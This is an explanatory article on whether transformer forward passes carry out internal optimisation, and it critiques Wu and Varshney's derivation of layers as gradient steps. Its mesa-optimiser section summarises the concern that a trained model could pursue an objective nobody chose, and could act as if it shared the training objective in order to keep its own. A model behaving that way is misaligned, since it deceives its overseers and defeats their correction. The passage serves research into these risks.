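# Whether transformer forward passes implement internal optimisation beyond next-token prediction

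## What a causal transformer computes and what optimising inside it could mean

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Almost all language models today are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next, and nobody programs in any other goal. Several research groups have nonetheless argued that the trained network, with its weights fixed, performs its own optimisation every time it processes a text.

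Wu and Varshney (2023), in *A Meta-Learning Perspective on Transformers for Causal Language Modeling*, claim that the forward pass (one run of the trained network from input to prediction) is an inner optimisation process in which each layer moves the current token's representation toward a cluster. They say this process optimises for both the clustering and next-token prediction, the task the network was trained on.

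Whether they are right depends on measurements and on what counts as "optimisation", a term people in this debate have used to mean quite different things.

### One token through the network

Given the text "The next speaker was Barack", and treating each word as one token, the network first replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. This is a list of a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a very large one. Every layer then changes the vector at each position, which is called the token representation. The vector at "Barack" initially represents that word and must become a prediction of what follows.

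*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) starts with a network that has no layers, so the embedding goes straight to the output. Its prediction depends only on the current token, so the best it can do is reproduce how often each token follows that one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Any more complex prediction requires layers, each of which has two parts.

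The attention part moves information between positions. Write $z_i$ for the vector at position $i$, and $n$ for the position of "Barack". An attention head uses learned matrices to compute a query $q_n = W_Q z_n$ and, for every position up to $n$, a key $k_i = W_K z_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V z_i$. Leaving out a constant scale factor, it then computes

$$a_i = \frac{e^{k_i \cdot q_n}}{\sum_{j \le n} e^{k_j \cdot q_n}}, \qquad \text{output} = W_O \sum_{i \le n} a_i v_i .$$

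The weights $a_i$ are positive and add up to one, so the head takes a weighted average of the values and multiplies it by one more matrix. This is how a list of the evening's guests in an earlier sentence can affect the prediction at "Barack". The transformer is causal because the sums stop at $n$, so the computation at each token can use only that token and the ones before it. A layer runs several heads side by side and adds up their outputs.

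The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\phi(W_1 z_n)$, where $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Each part adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it, and Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream. The vector has the same number of entries at every depth, so researchers can feed an intermediate one to the output stage and see what the network would have predicted had it stopped there. A long series of additions to one vector also closely resembles, in form, the series of steps that an optimiser takes. The resemblance is suggestive, but it follows from the architecture and also appears in image-recognition networks with additive layers.

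Between these steps the network normalises the vector. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) describes a common form, which divides the vector by its length and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. This keeps the numbers from growing too large. Designs differ on where this happens. Wu and Varshney's equations normalise the running sum itself after every addition. Elhage and colleagues describe normalising only the copy that each layer takes as input, so the running sum can keep growing. Anyone measuring the length of these vectors therefore has to know which design the network uses.

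The output head follows the last layer and is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the final vector gives each token a score, and a softmax (the same exponentiate-and-divide operation as in attention) turns the scores into probabilities. The next-token loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually follows. If that token is "Obama", the loss is 0.69 when its probability was 0.5 and 4.6 when its probability was 0.01.

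### Gradient descent, in training and after it

Gradient descent lowers a quantity by changing its inputs, a little at a time, in the direction in which the quantity falls fastest. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* has a small example. To find the square root of two, take the quantity $(x^2-2)^2$, which is zero exactly when $x$ is that root. Its slope is $4x(x^2-2)$, so with a step size of 0.05 the whole method is the line

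$$x \leftarrow x - 0.05 \cdot 4x(x^2-2).$$

From a first guess of 1 it gives 1.2, then 1.33, 1.39, 1.41.

Training a transformer is the same procedure with the weights in place of $x$ and the next-token loss over a great deal of text in place of $(x^2-2)^2$. This is the outer optimisation, and it ends when training ends. During a forward pass the weights are fixed and only the token representations change, so an inner optimisation would have to work on those. No program computes a gradient during the pass, so the layers would have to have learned additions that amount to gradient steps. Wu and Varshney set out to derive this from the equations.

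### Three things that "inner optimisation" could mean

The weakest claim is layerwise descent, meaning that some quantity falls steadily from one layer to the next. Wu and Varshney applied the output head after every layer of GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, and found that the next-token loss tended to fall with depth. This is optimisation only in a weak sense, since long division also gets nearer to the answer with every digit and few people would describe it as minimising an error.

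In-context fitting is the more specific claim that the forward pass fits a small model to data in the prompt. Suppose a prompt gives the pairs (1, 3), (2, 6) and (5, 15), and then the number 4. To answer 12, the network must somehow infer the rule "times three". In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on problems of this kind, with a new rule in every prompt. After training, a single attention layer without the softmax made almost exactly the predictions that one step of gradient descent on the prompt's pairs would give. The claim specifies both the quantity that falls, which is the error on the prompt's examples, and the model being fitted, which is a linear rule that exists only for the length of the prompt.

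The strongest sense of internal optimisation is search, in which the network compares candidates by an objective that it represents. The clearest example is a recurrent network (one that applies the same layers repeatedly), not a transformer. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses a recurrent network that learned by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, cannot pull them, and can ruin a level with one wrong push. Groups of activations in the network record, for each square, which way a box will leave it. The weights between these activations extend a path forward from each box and backward from each target. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete for a box, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

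To check that the network used these paths, Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the stored contents of the 59 path channels, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Wiping the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also wiped a random 37 of the path channels, which reduced it by 41.3%.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) had studied the same type of agent and set three conditions for internal planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. These conditions are a fair test for search in any network, and layerwise descent meets none of them. The nearest cases among transformers are chess networks, in which researchers have found evidence of look-ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of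 chess neural networks* (2025) examines this behaviour.

Evidence for one of the three senses should not be counted as partial evidence for the next. A network could search thoroughly without a steady fall in loss, because the answer reaches the output only when the search is over.

### The mesa-optimiser and why people worry about it

Much of the interest in the stronger senses goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, policies) for those that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". This definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, so behaviour that happens to maximise something does not qualify. The paper calls a trained model that is itself an optimiser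 in this sense a mesa-optimiser. The model's own objective is its mesa-objective, as distinct from the base objective used in training, which here is the next-token loss.

Why would training produce such a thing? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Let $P$ be the total optimisation effort that training can spend, and let $N$ be the number of different situations, each of which needs its own way of acting. A model may do an amount $x$ of optimising for itself when it runs, and it costs training $f(x)$ to build a model that can. Whatever training has left must stretch over all $N$ situations, whereas $x$ applies in full to each one. So the best choice is

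$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x ,$$

and as $N$ grows, the second term dominates. In varied environments it pays to build a searcher and let it work out each case as it comes.

How this applies to a transformer trained on text is unclear. The extreme variety of text may favour internal optimisation. Text is also written by people who plan and pursue goals, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to model them could reuse the same mechanisms to do its own optimisation. They expect mesa-optimisers to be less likely when running time is limited and more likely when the system has memory between steps. A single forward pass has a fixed number of layers and cannot loop, so any search has to fit within that depth.

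Hubinger and colleagues worry about the mesa-objective, which no programmer chose. For example, an agent might be rewarded for reaching doors in training mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward there, so training doesn't distinguish the two goals. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent may navigate skilfully to the furniture. They compare this to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced humans, who care about other things and sometimes decide against having children. They also worry that a model capable enough to understand its training might behave as if it shared the base objective in order to keep its own.

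Their examples come mostly from reinforcement learning, where a model acts and receives rewards. *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a teaching text from November 2026, repeats the argument and extends it to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including next-word predictors.

Of the three senses, only internal search clearly raises this worry. Layerwise descent on the next-token loss does not, because the quantity that falls is the training objective itself. Whether in-context fitting does is disputed. Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimisers. In comments on the link post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, davidad took the result as strong evidence that mesa-optimisers exist in practice, while nostalgebraist found the label empty. Nostalgebraist argued that these networks cannot optimise a different objective. They have one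 fixed routine, which coincides with a gradient step on squared error, and any program "optimises" some function if one may choose the function afterwards. This objection seems right under the 2019 definition, because it is hard to identify where a single attention layer represents the squared error. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise say that in-context regression does not amount to agentic behaviour.

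### Bottle caps, livers and valleys

Hubinger and colleagues define optimisers by their internal structure because of an example that Abram Demski thought up and Daniel Filan popularised in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*. A bottle cap is a rigid object that does no optimising itself, although its designer did. It would still count as an optimiser under a definition that only required a goal to be met much better with the system than without it, since the water would spill or evaporate without the cap. Filan uses his liver to show that excluding simple objects would not fix this definition. His liver is complicated, and his bank balance would be far lower without it, but it is not optimising his bank balance.

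The definition also excludes some real optimisers, as Filan points out in a later note, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose someone works hard for a result while a backup stands ready to produce it if they stop. The person is optimising, even though removing them would not change the result.

Filan wanted a definition that one could check from a system's code without running it. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had developed one. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge the same gap and say that it makes it hard to judge whether a given model is a mesa-optimiser.

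Flint proposes a definition that an experimenter can at least test. An optimising system moves from a broad range of starting configurations toward a much smaller target set, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. The square-root program meets this definition because it still arrives at 1.414 if $x$ is overwritten halfway through. A ball rolling into a valley also meets it, despite having no represented objective, so the definition admits systems that the 2019 one excludes. The bottle cap fails because a water molecule placed outside the bottle does not go back in. Flint thinks the question about the liver is badly put, because the person earning money within an economy is an optimising system that need not have one organ that does the optimising.

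Flint lists a feed-forward network that recognises faces as an AI system that is not an optimising system. A transformer's forward pass is also feed-forward, but its layers add in sequence to one running vector, so we can still test for optimisation by changing the vector at a middle layer and checking whether later layers bring it back. The architecture gives no reason to expect that they will because, as Elhage and colleagues note, whatever is added to the vector stays there unless a later layer removes it. Recovery would therefore be evidence that the forward pass is optimising, whereas a falling loss would not.

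### Two kinds of clustering

Wu and Varshney's other claimed objective, clustering, is also ambiguous. "Paris" comes next after both "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower stands in". If the vectors at "is" and "in" lie close together at the end of the network, that is clustering across prompts, which is the kind Wu and Varshney looked for. They collected the last-token vectors of many sequences, grouped them with k-means (a standard algorithm that assigns points to the nearest of several centres), and compared the groups with the tokens that came next.

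Clustering within a prompt means that the vectors of its tokens, such as the five in "The capital of France is", draw together as they pass through the layers. Geshkovski and colleagues study this in a transformer reduced to attention and normalisation, treating the layers as moments in time and the tokens as particles on a sphere. They find that the particles quickly form a few clusters, which then merge very slowly into one. They also tested a trained model, ALBERT, on a single Wikipedia paragraph and found that the similarity between pairs of tokens rose through all 24 layers. ALBERT lets each token attend to later ones as well, but *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves that tokens eventually collapse to one point under a simplified causal attention too.

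Grouping vectors across prompts by next token helps the output head predict, but complete clustering within a prompt would prevent it from predicting well. The output head has to predict "capital" after "The" and "of" after "capital". If all five vectors had merged, it would give the same probabilities at every position.

The literature often blurs this distinction. Geshkovski and colleagues connect their clusters to next-token prediction by treating the final cloud of tokens as the distribution over the next token, so that few clusters mean few likely outcomes. But a causal transformer computes that distribution from only the last vector in the cloud. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024), in *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models*, also work with the tokens of a single input and call clustering a key element in applications like next-token prediction. A theorem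 about tokens merging inside one text does not support Wu and Varshney's claim, and their k-means results do not test the theorem.

### A means or a second objective

"Optimisation beyond next-token prediction" can mean that the network optimises for a second objective alongside prediction, or only that it has learned a particular way to predict well. Wu and Varshney use both meanings, since in their conclusion they say the inner process has "two-fold objectives", while elsewhere they say that clustering helps achieve the prediction objective.

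The output head alone largely explains how clustering across prompts could arise as a means of predicting the next token. The score for "Paris" is the dot product of the final vector with the "Paris" row of the output head's matrix. Every vector that "Paris" should follow must have a high product with that row and lower products with the others, so training on next-token loss alone already pushes those vectors into the same region. To show a second objective, one would have to find cases where the network tightens its clusters even though prediction gets worse. Training tends to remove such cases from familiar text, so they would have to be found in unfamiliar text, like the blue doors.

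Finding a quantity inside the network whose formula differs from the training loss is not enough either. The in-context learners of von Oswald and colleagues were scored in training on the final question, and they do well on it by reducing a different quantity, the error on the examples in the prompt.

The Sokoban network is a harder case. Its training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no trace of path length in the values it uses to rank plans. It usually takes the shorter path anyway, because that path connects box and target first. They used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

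## The derivation of each layer as a gradient step

Wu and Varshney argue for inner optimisation from the transformer's equations before they measure anything. They rewrite each trained weight matrix as a sum of the gradients that produced it, substitute the sum into the layer, and interpret the layer's output as a gradient step on the current token representation. The rewriting is exact for any network trained by plain gradient descent, but the interpretation needs further assumptions. A network with two tokens and two training examples is enough to show where the interpretation fails.

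### Trained weights as a sum of past gradients

A linear layer turns an input vector $x$ into $y = Wx$. Suppose training goes through the text one token at a time. Write $x_t$ for the layer's input at step $t$, and $g_t$ for the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the layer's output at that step. The gradient with respect to the weights is then the outer product $g_t x_t^\top$, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th entry of $g_t$ times the $j$-th entry of $x_t$. Plain gradient descent multiplies this matrix by a step size $\eta_t$ and subtracts it from the weights. After $T$ steps,

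$$W = W_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\, g_t x_t^\top ,$$

where $W_0$ holds the starting weights. Now apply $W$ to a new input $x$. Since $x_t^\top x$ is a single number, the dot product of the old input and the new one,

$$W x = W_0\, x - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\, (x_t \cdot x)\, g_t .$$

This second expression is the dual form, which Wu and Varshney take from *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022). It gives the same output as the weight matrix by comparing the new input with every input the layer received in training and adding up the old gradients, each weighted by how closely its input matches the new one. Irie and colleagues describe it as attention over the whole training run, without the softmax. They claim no new mathematics and trace the result to 1964 work on the perceptron, an early single-layer network.

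Wu and Varshney then assume that $W_0$ is small enough to replace with zero, which leaves only the sum of old gradients.

### Two examples and a query

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and the output head takes vectors with two entries as input. The first row of $W$ scores A and the second scores B. The weights start at zero, and the step size is 1.

The first training example is the vector (1, 0), followed by A. With zero weights both logits (the scores before the softmax) are 0, so both probabilities are 0.5. The gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the true token. Here that is (0.5, 0.5) − (1, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5). The second example is (0, 1), followed by B. The logits are again 0, because the first update changed only the first column, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.5). Subtracting the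 two outer products leaves

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the query (0.8, 0.6), multiplying by $W$ gives logits of (0.1, −0.1). The dual form gets there without $W$. The query has a dot product of 0.8 with the first example and 0.6 with the second, so the output is

$$0.8\,(0.5, -0.5) + 0.6\,(-0.5, 0.5) = (0.1, -0.1).$$

The head leans toward A because the query resembles the A example more.

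Suppose the next token is B. The softmax turns these logits into probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, so the true gradient is (0.55, −0.55) and the loss falls fastest in the direction (−0.55, 0.55). The head's output points in the opposite direction and raises the loss from 0.69, its value when both logits are zero, to 0.80. If the next token had been A, the same output would have lowered the loss to 0.60. The output is the same in both cases because the head does not receive the next token as input, but the true gradient depends on that token.

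Training again from zero on a single vector, (1, −1), followed by A, produces exactly the same matrix $W$. The dual form now compares the query with one past example instead of weighing two against each other, but the forward pass is the same computation on the same numbers. Irie and colleagues note that a linear layer has more than one such decomposition. They prefer the one based on training history because it links predictions to training data, which is a good reason if the aim is to explain where a prediction came from. It gives weaker support to a claim about what the network does when it runs, since the running network contains only $W$.

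### The output head as a vote, and the step to clusters

For a real vocabulary the head's dual form, with zero starting weights, is

$$\text{logits}(z) \approx \sum_{t} \eta_t\, (\hat z_t \cdot z)\,(e_t - p_t),$$

where $z$ is the current final vector, $\hat z_t$ is the final vector at some position in the training text, $e_t$ has a 1 at the token that came next there, and $p_t$ holds the probabilities that the network gave at the time. Every past position raises the score of the token that followed it and lowers the scores of the others, and it does so more strongly the better its vector matches the current one. This looks like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by a vote among the most similar known cases.

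The March 2024 revision of Wu and Varshney's preprint uses this vote to explain why layers would cluster vectors. The vote favours "Paris" when the current vector is close to past vectors that "Paris" followed and far from the rest. Layers that prepare a vector for the head should therefore move it toward such a group. Doing so also lowers the next-token loss, so the preprint treats both clustering and lowering this loss as objectives of the inner process.

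The head only loosely resembles a nearest-neighbour vote. A dot product increases with a vector's length as well as its closeness to the query. If the second training vector in the example had been (0, 2), its dot product with the query would have been 1.2, and the head would have favoured B, although the query is much nearer to (1, 0). Dot products can also be negative. For the query (−0.8, 0.6), the A example's update is multiplied by −0.8 and so counts against A. Past examples are also weighted unequally, because the factor $e_t - p_t$ shrinks as the network learns. A second pass over the first example would add an update only about half as large as the first (0.27 against 0.5), since the network would already give A a probability of 0.73.

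Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, used a related decomposition to study an image classifier that had mistaken an antelope for a deer. The training images that counted most strongly against the right answer showed antelopes together with other animals and were labelled as the other animal. These negative votes help explain the error, but a vote among neighbours would not normally include votes against a class from images that contain it.

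Irie and colleagues tested how well a test image's similarity to the training images tracks a network's predictions. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, recorded all 384,000 inputs that each layer received, and added up the dot products between a test image and the training images of each digit. Among test images that the network classified correctly, the digit with the largest total was the right one 75% of the time in the first layer and 85% in the last. Among images it got wrong, the digit with the largest total in the last layer matched the network's answer only 60% of the time. The training images with the largest individual dot products were often misleading, and for one image of a six they included zeros. These totals left out the error signals. The full sum includes them and reproduces the layer's output exactly.

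The vectors $\hat z_t$ pose a further difficulty for clustering. The network produced them during training, when its earlier layers had different weights, and the finished network would produce different vectors from the same texts. A current vector could therefore match a group in the training record that is no longer a group in the finished network, and the dual form cannot rule this out.

The vote equals the dot product with the "Paris" row of the output head, because that row is the sum of the past vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient. Clustering can therefore be explained more simply from the output head alone, without referring to the training history.

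### Attention and the feed-forward part

Inside a layer, Wu and Varshney apply the dual form to the last matrix of each part. For an attention head this is $W_O$. Its input is the weighted average of values, $u_n = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and its output is $y_n = W_O u_n$. With hats for quantities recorded in training, and zero starting weights,

$$W_O u_n \approx -\sum_t \eta_t\, (\hat u_t \cdot u_n)\, \nabla_{\hat y_t} L .$$

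The head thus performs two retrievals, first using softmax attention to collect information from the prompt and then using the result to query the training history.

The gradients in this sum are gradients at the head's output, and an optimiser of token representations would need gradients at the representations. Wu and Varshney convert one into the other with the chain rule, writing $\nabla_{\hat y_t} L = A_t \nabla_{\hat z_t} L$ with $A_t = (\partial \hat z_t / \partial \hat y_t)^\top$. After adding the output to the running vector and summing over heads $h$, they have

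$$z_n \leftarrow z_n - \sum_t \eta_t \sum_h w_t^h A_t^h\, \nabla_{\hat z_t} L ,$$

where $w_t^h$ is the dot product from the previous formula. The feed-forward part works the same way. There the matrix is $W_2$, its input is $a_n = \phi(W_1 z_n)$, the weights are the dot products $\hat a_t \cdot a_n$, and another set of matrices, $B_t$, takes the place of $A_t$.

So far, the formula contains only gradients from training. Wu and Varshney then treat the whole sum as an approximation of one transformed gradient, taken at the current representation $z_n$. They argue that past cases close to the current one can substitute for it "in a soft manner", with the dot products measuring closeness. On this account, each layer takes two approximate gradient steps, one in its attention part and one in its feed-forward part.

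The chain-rule step has a separate problem, because Wu and Varshney describe $\hat z_t$ as the module's input, which makes $A_t$ the derivative of an input with respect to the output that the network computes from it. The usual chain rule carries gradients from output to input, and reversing it requires an invertible computation. A single attention head isn't invertible, because it compresses the representation, from 768 numbers to 64 in the smallest GPT-2.

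This step can be repaired by letting $\hat z_t$ stand for the running vector just after the layer adds its output. Leaving normalisation aside, the gradient at the output equals the gradient at that vector, so $A_t$ becomes the identity matrix and drops out. The update is then a plain weighted sum of past gradients at past representations. In ordinary training, though, each of those gradients also includes its representation's effect on the losses at later positions, which attend to it, so the gradients in the sum are not purely about the next token.

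### Starting weights, optimisers and normalisation

Wu and Varshney acknowledge in the version published in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics: ACL 2024* that the transformer they analyse differs from those used in practice because its weights start at zero and it omits normalisation. These two assumptions differ in how much they matter.

They suggest that larger models come closer to the zero start, since common schemes draw smaller starting weights for wider layers. They also offer this as a possible reason why GPT-2's loss showed no obvious fall across layers. But a wider layer also adds up more terms, and *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) works out the combined effect. If the starting weights are random with standard deviation $\sigma$, a layer with $n$ outputs multiplies the length of a typical input by about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$.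 This factor is 1 for a square layer of width 100 with $\sigma = 0.1$, and it is still 1 at width 10,000 with $\sigma = 0.01$, although the individual weights are ten times smaller. The paper also shows that under some common scaling rules the changes made by training fade as width grows, which would make the starting weights relatively more important in large models.

A better argument for neglecting $W_0$ comes from weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The usual way to apply it is the optimiser AdamW, which *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) calls the standard reference for transformer language models. For a single weight $w$, one update is

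$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\lambda w + \frac{m}{\sqrt{s} + \epsilon}\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the decay, $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradients, $s$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *LLaMA* (2023) reports a decay of 0.1 and batches of 4 million tokens. Its smaller models trained on a trillion tokens, or about 250,000 steps. At an average learning rate of 0.00015, for instance, this decay would shrink the starting weights' contribution to about 2% of its original size. It would also shrink the oldest gradients in the sum, which are the most out of date.

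However, the sum of outer products no longer holds under the same optimiser, because dividing by $\sqrt{s}$ rescales each entry of the gradient matrix separately. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) note in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that early in training, with a small learning rate, Adam (AdamW without the separate decay) behaves roughly as if it kept only the sign of each entry. Suppose one batch contains the A example three times and the B example once. Plain gradient descent from zero makes the A column three times the size of the B column, whereas a sign step makes them the same size. Later in training, each update depends on the whole history of gradients. Malladi and colleagues cite a proof that with large batches no kernel (a function that scores the similarity of two examples) can describe Adam's training in general.

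The derivation still holds under other departures from plain gradient descent. Batches put several terms of the sum into one step, momentum changes the coefficients, and gradient clipping changes the step size. But almost no leading model uses an optimiser that fits the derivation. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 language models that scored highest on one index, and all those with a disclosed optimiser use a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. Muon transforms the averaged gradient matrix as a whole, so it does not preserve the sum either.

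Experiments could close this gap. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) found that plain gradient descent without momentum is competitive with Adam for language models when batches are very small, down to a single sequence. A researcher could train a modest transformer this way, record the inputs and gradients, and compute the dual form for every layer. Nobody can do this from the released GPT-2 or LLaMA weights alone, because the method needs that record. Irie and colleagues say their analysis does not apply to already trained models.

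Normalisation doesn't change the dual form, because $W_O$ and $W_2$ are linear layers whatever their inputs. It does affect the gradient step, although the ACL text omits it "to isolate the core mechanisms". Rescaling the running vector itself, as in the March 2024 preprint's equations, can undo part or all of a step. For example, if the vector is (3, 4) and the layer adds (0.6, 0.8), the vector grows longer but keeps its direction, so dividing by its length removes the whole change. GPT-2 and LLaMA normalise only the copy that each part reads, so the addition survives, but it counts for less in later layers as the running vector grows. Normalisation helps the vote in the output head, because among vectors of similar length, the one with the largest dot product is the nearest.

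### From old gradients to the current one

Even if all of these assumptions held, the sum would still consist of gradients from other texts at earlier times, whereas the claim is about the gradient at the current text. As the two-token example showed, no layer can compute the true gradient for the next token. At best, it could approximate the average gradient over the possible next tokens. If texts like the current one continued with A 70% of the time, a push toward A would lower the average loss but raise the loss in the other 30% of cases. Wu and Varshney's claim is coherent, and probably most defensible, if it refers to this average gradient. Even then, it holds only if the heavily weighted past cases are similar to the current one and their recorded gradients still resemble those the finished network would produce.

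There is a general reason to doubt the second condition. Suppose training reaches a minimum of the average loss, with no weight decay. The gradients of all the training examples then cancel, so $\sum_i g_i x_i^\top = 0$ when every $g_i$ is computed with the final weights. With these gradients and equal step sizes, the dual form gives an output of zero for every query. The layer's real output is not zero, and it consists entirely of errors that the network made earlier in training and has since corrected.

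Yeh and colleagues prove a result that avoids this for the last layer. If training minimises the loss plus a penalty $\lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$ and reaches a point where the total gradient is zero, then

$$W = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i x_i^\top ,$$

with all $n$ gradients taken at the final weights and no starting weights left over. They checked it on an image classifier by retraining the last layer until it satisfied the condition, and the predictions rebuilt from the sum correlated almost perfectly with the real ones. Language models do not satisfy the condition, because, as Marek and colleagues point out, their training usually stops far short of convergence. And this cleaner sum is still made of gradients at the training examples. It predicts well when similar texts had similar continuations, which is true of any good predictor.

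The derivation also applies too widely to establish inner optimisation on its own. Irie and colleagues' experiments used image classifiers and a recurrent language model, and the dual form was exact for all of them. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) extends the idea from single layers to whole models. With very small steps, the output of any differentiable model trained by gradient descent is approximately its initial output plus a sum over training examples, each weighted by its similarity to the query. If such a sum were enough for inner optimisation, Flint's example of a non-optimiser, a face-recognition network, would be optimising too, and so would a one-layer perceptron. Wu and Varshney's version requires layers that add to a running vector, but many image classifiers have those as well.

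### The matrix in front of the gradient

In Wu and Varshney's formula, a layer follows the gradient multiplied by a matrix. They compare this product to a preconditioned gradient, as in Newton's method, where the matrix captures the curvature of the loss. This claim is much easier to satisfy than the claim that a layer follows the gradient itself.

Let the gradient be $g = (1, 0)$, so that the loss falls fastest in the direction (−1, 0). A preconditioned step is $-Mg$ for some matrix $M$. For any direction $(a, b)$ at all, choose

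$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -a & 0 \\ -b & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad -Mg = (a, b).$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the step goes straight uphill. If $M$ is unrestricted, every possible layer counts as taking a preconditioned gradient step, including one that makes the prediction worse. The matrices in the original derivation are particular derivatives, but Wu and Varshney do not show that these derivatives have the properties a preconditioner needs. The derivation also has a separate matrix for every past step and every head, so the sum is not one matrix times one gradient.

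The standard remedy is to require a symmetric positive definite $M$, which means that $g^\top M g$ is positive for every non-zero $g$. A small step $-Mg$ then changes the loss by about $-g^\top M g$, so the loss must fall. But Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, prove that the converse is also true for small steps. Whenever a step lowers a smooth loss, some positive definite matrix turns the negative gradient into that step. The only condition is that the angle between the two is less than 90 degrees. With $g = (1, 0)$, even the nearly sideways step (−0.01, 1) qualifies, by way of

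$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & -1 \\ -1 & 101 \end{pmatrix}.$$

About half of all random small steps pass this test. Shoji and colleagues mention the layers of a network among the cases their result covers.

So if the matrix is positive definite, "this layer performs preconditioned gradient descent on the loss" means little more than "this layer lowers the loss", and one can only find out by measuring. The derivation adds nothing to such a measurement. A more demanding test would ask how distorted the matrix has to be. Shoji and colleagues give the smallest possible ratio between its largest and smallest eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches different directions) as

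$$\kappa = \frac{1 + |\sin\psi|}{1 - |\sin\psi|},$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the step and the negative gradient. A true gradient step has a ratio of 1. At 60 degrees the ratio is about 14, and at 89 degrees it is about 13,000. Anyone who wants to argue that layers follow the gradient could measure this angle at every layer and compare it with the angle for layers of a network that nobody would call an optimiser.

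### What each version claims

Wu and Varshney's conclusion varies between versions of their work, both in the objective they describe and in their confidence. In the abstract of the first preprint, from 2023, they report an inner optimisation process "within the Transformer", while in its conclusion they say the paper shows that such a process is plausible. The objective there is close to the next-token loss, and neither passage mentions clustering. In *Transformer-based Causal Language Models from a Meta-Learning Perspective*, a version for a NeurIPS 2023 workshop, they describe a process that "may happen" within the transformer. They claim two objectives, clustering and next-token prediction, only in the March 2024 revision of the preprint.

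In the ACL version of August 2024, Wu and Varshney discuss only prediction, so anyone who cites them for the claim that the forward pass optimises for clustering is relying on the March 2024 preprint. The ACL abstract again says "may happen", and the headings of the derivation say that attention and the feed-forward part "may approximate an optimization step". Wu and Varshney are less cautious when they discuss the experiments, writing that the clearer fall in loss in larger models indicates that the transformer "indeed conducts an inner optimization process".

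## Experiments on whether representations group by next token

Wu and Varshney tested whether trained networks group the vectors of prompts with similar continuations. They ran two studies on synthetic text, so they knew the rule behind every sequence. Both studies found groups, but the next token alone did not define the groups.

### Ten grammars and a small network

The dual form needs a record of every input from training, which takes too much memory for a large model, so Wu and Varshney built a tiny language for the experiment in their March 2024 preprint. They generated ten random regular expressions, patterns that describe sets of strings (for example, "one or more a's, then b or c"), and treated each as a simple grammar. They sampled 341 training sequences in total, over a vocabulary of 28 symbols, and 20 validation sequences from each grammar. The network follows the GPT-2 design,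 with six layers, vectors of 64 numbers and about 204,000 weights. To match the derivation, they trained it with plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate of 1.0, without weight decay, for 174 epochs (passes through the data).

They then ran k-means at every layer on the vectors at each sequence's last token, and compared the resulting clusters with three sets of labels: the next token, the grammar that produced the sequence, and the two combined. Their main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when each cluster contains one label and most of that label's examples. In their plots, the scores generally improve with depth and with training, on both training and validation sequences. The combined label fits better than the next token alone. Wu and Varshney infer that the vectors cluster by grammar, and within each grammar by next token.

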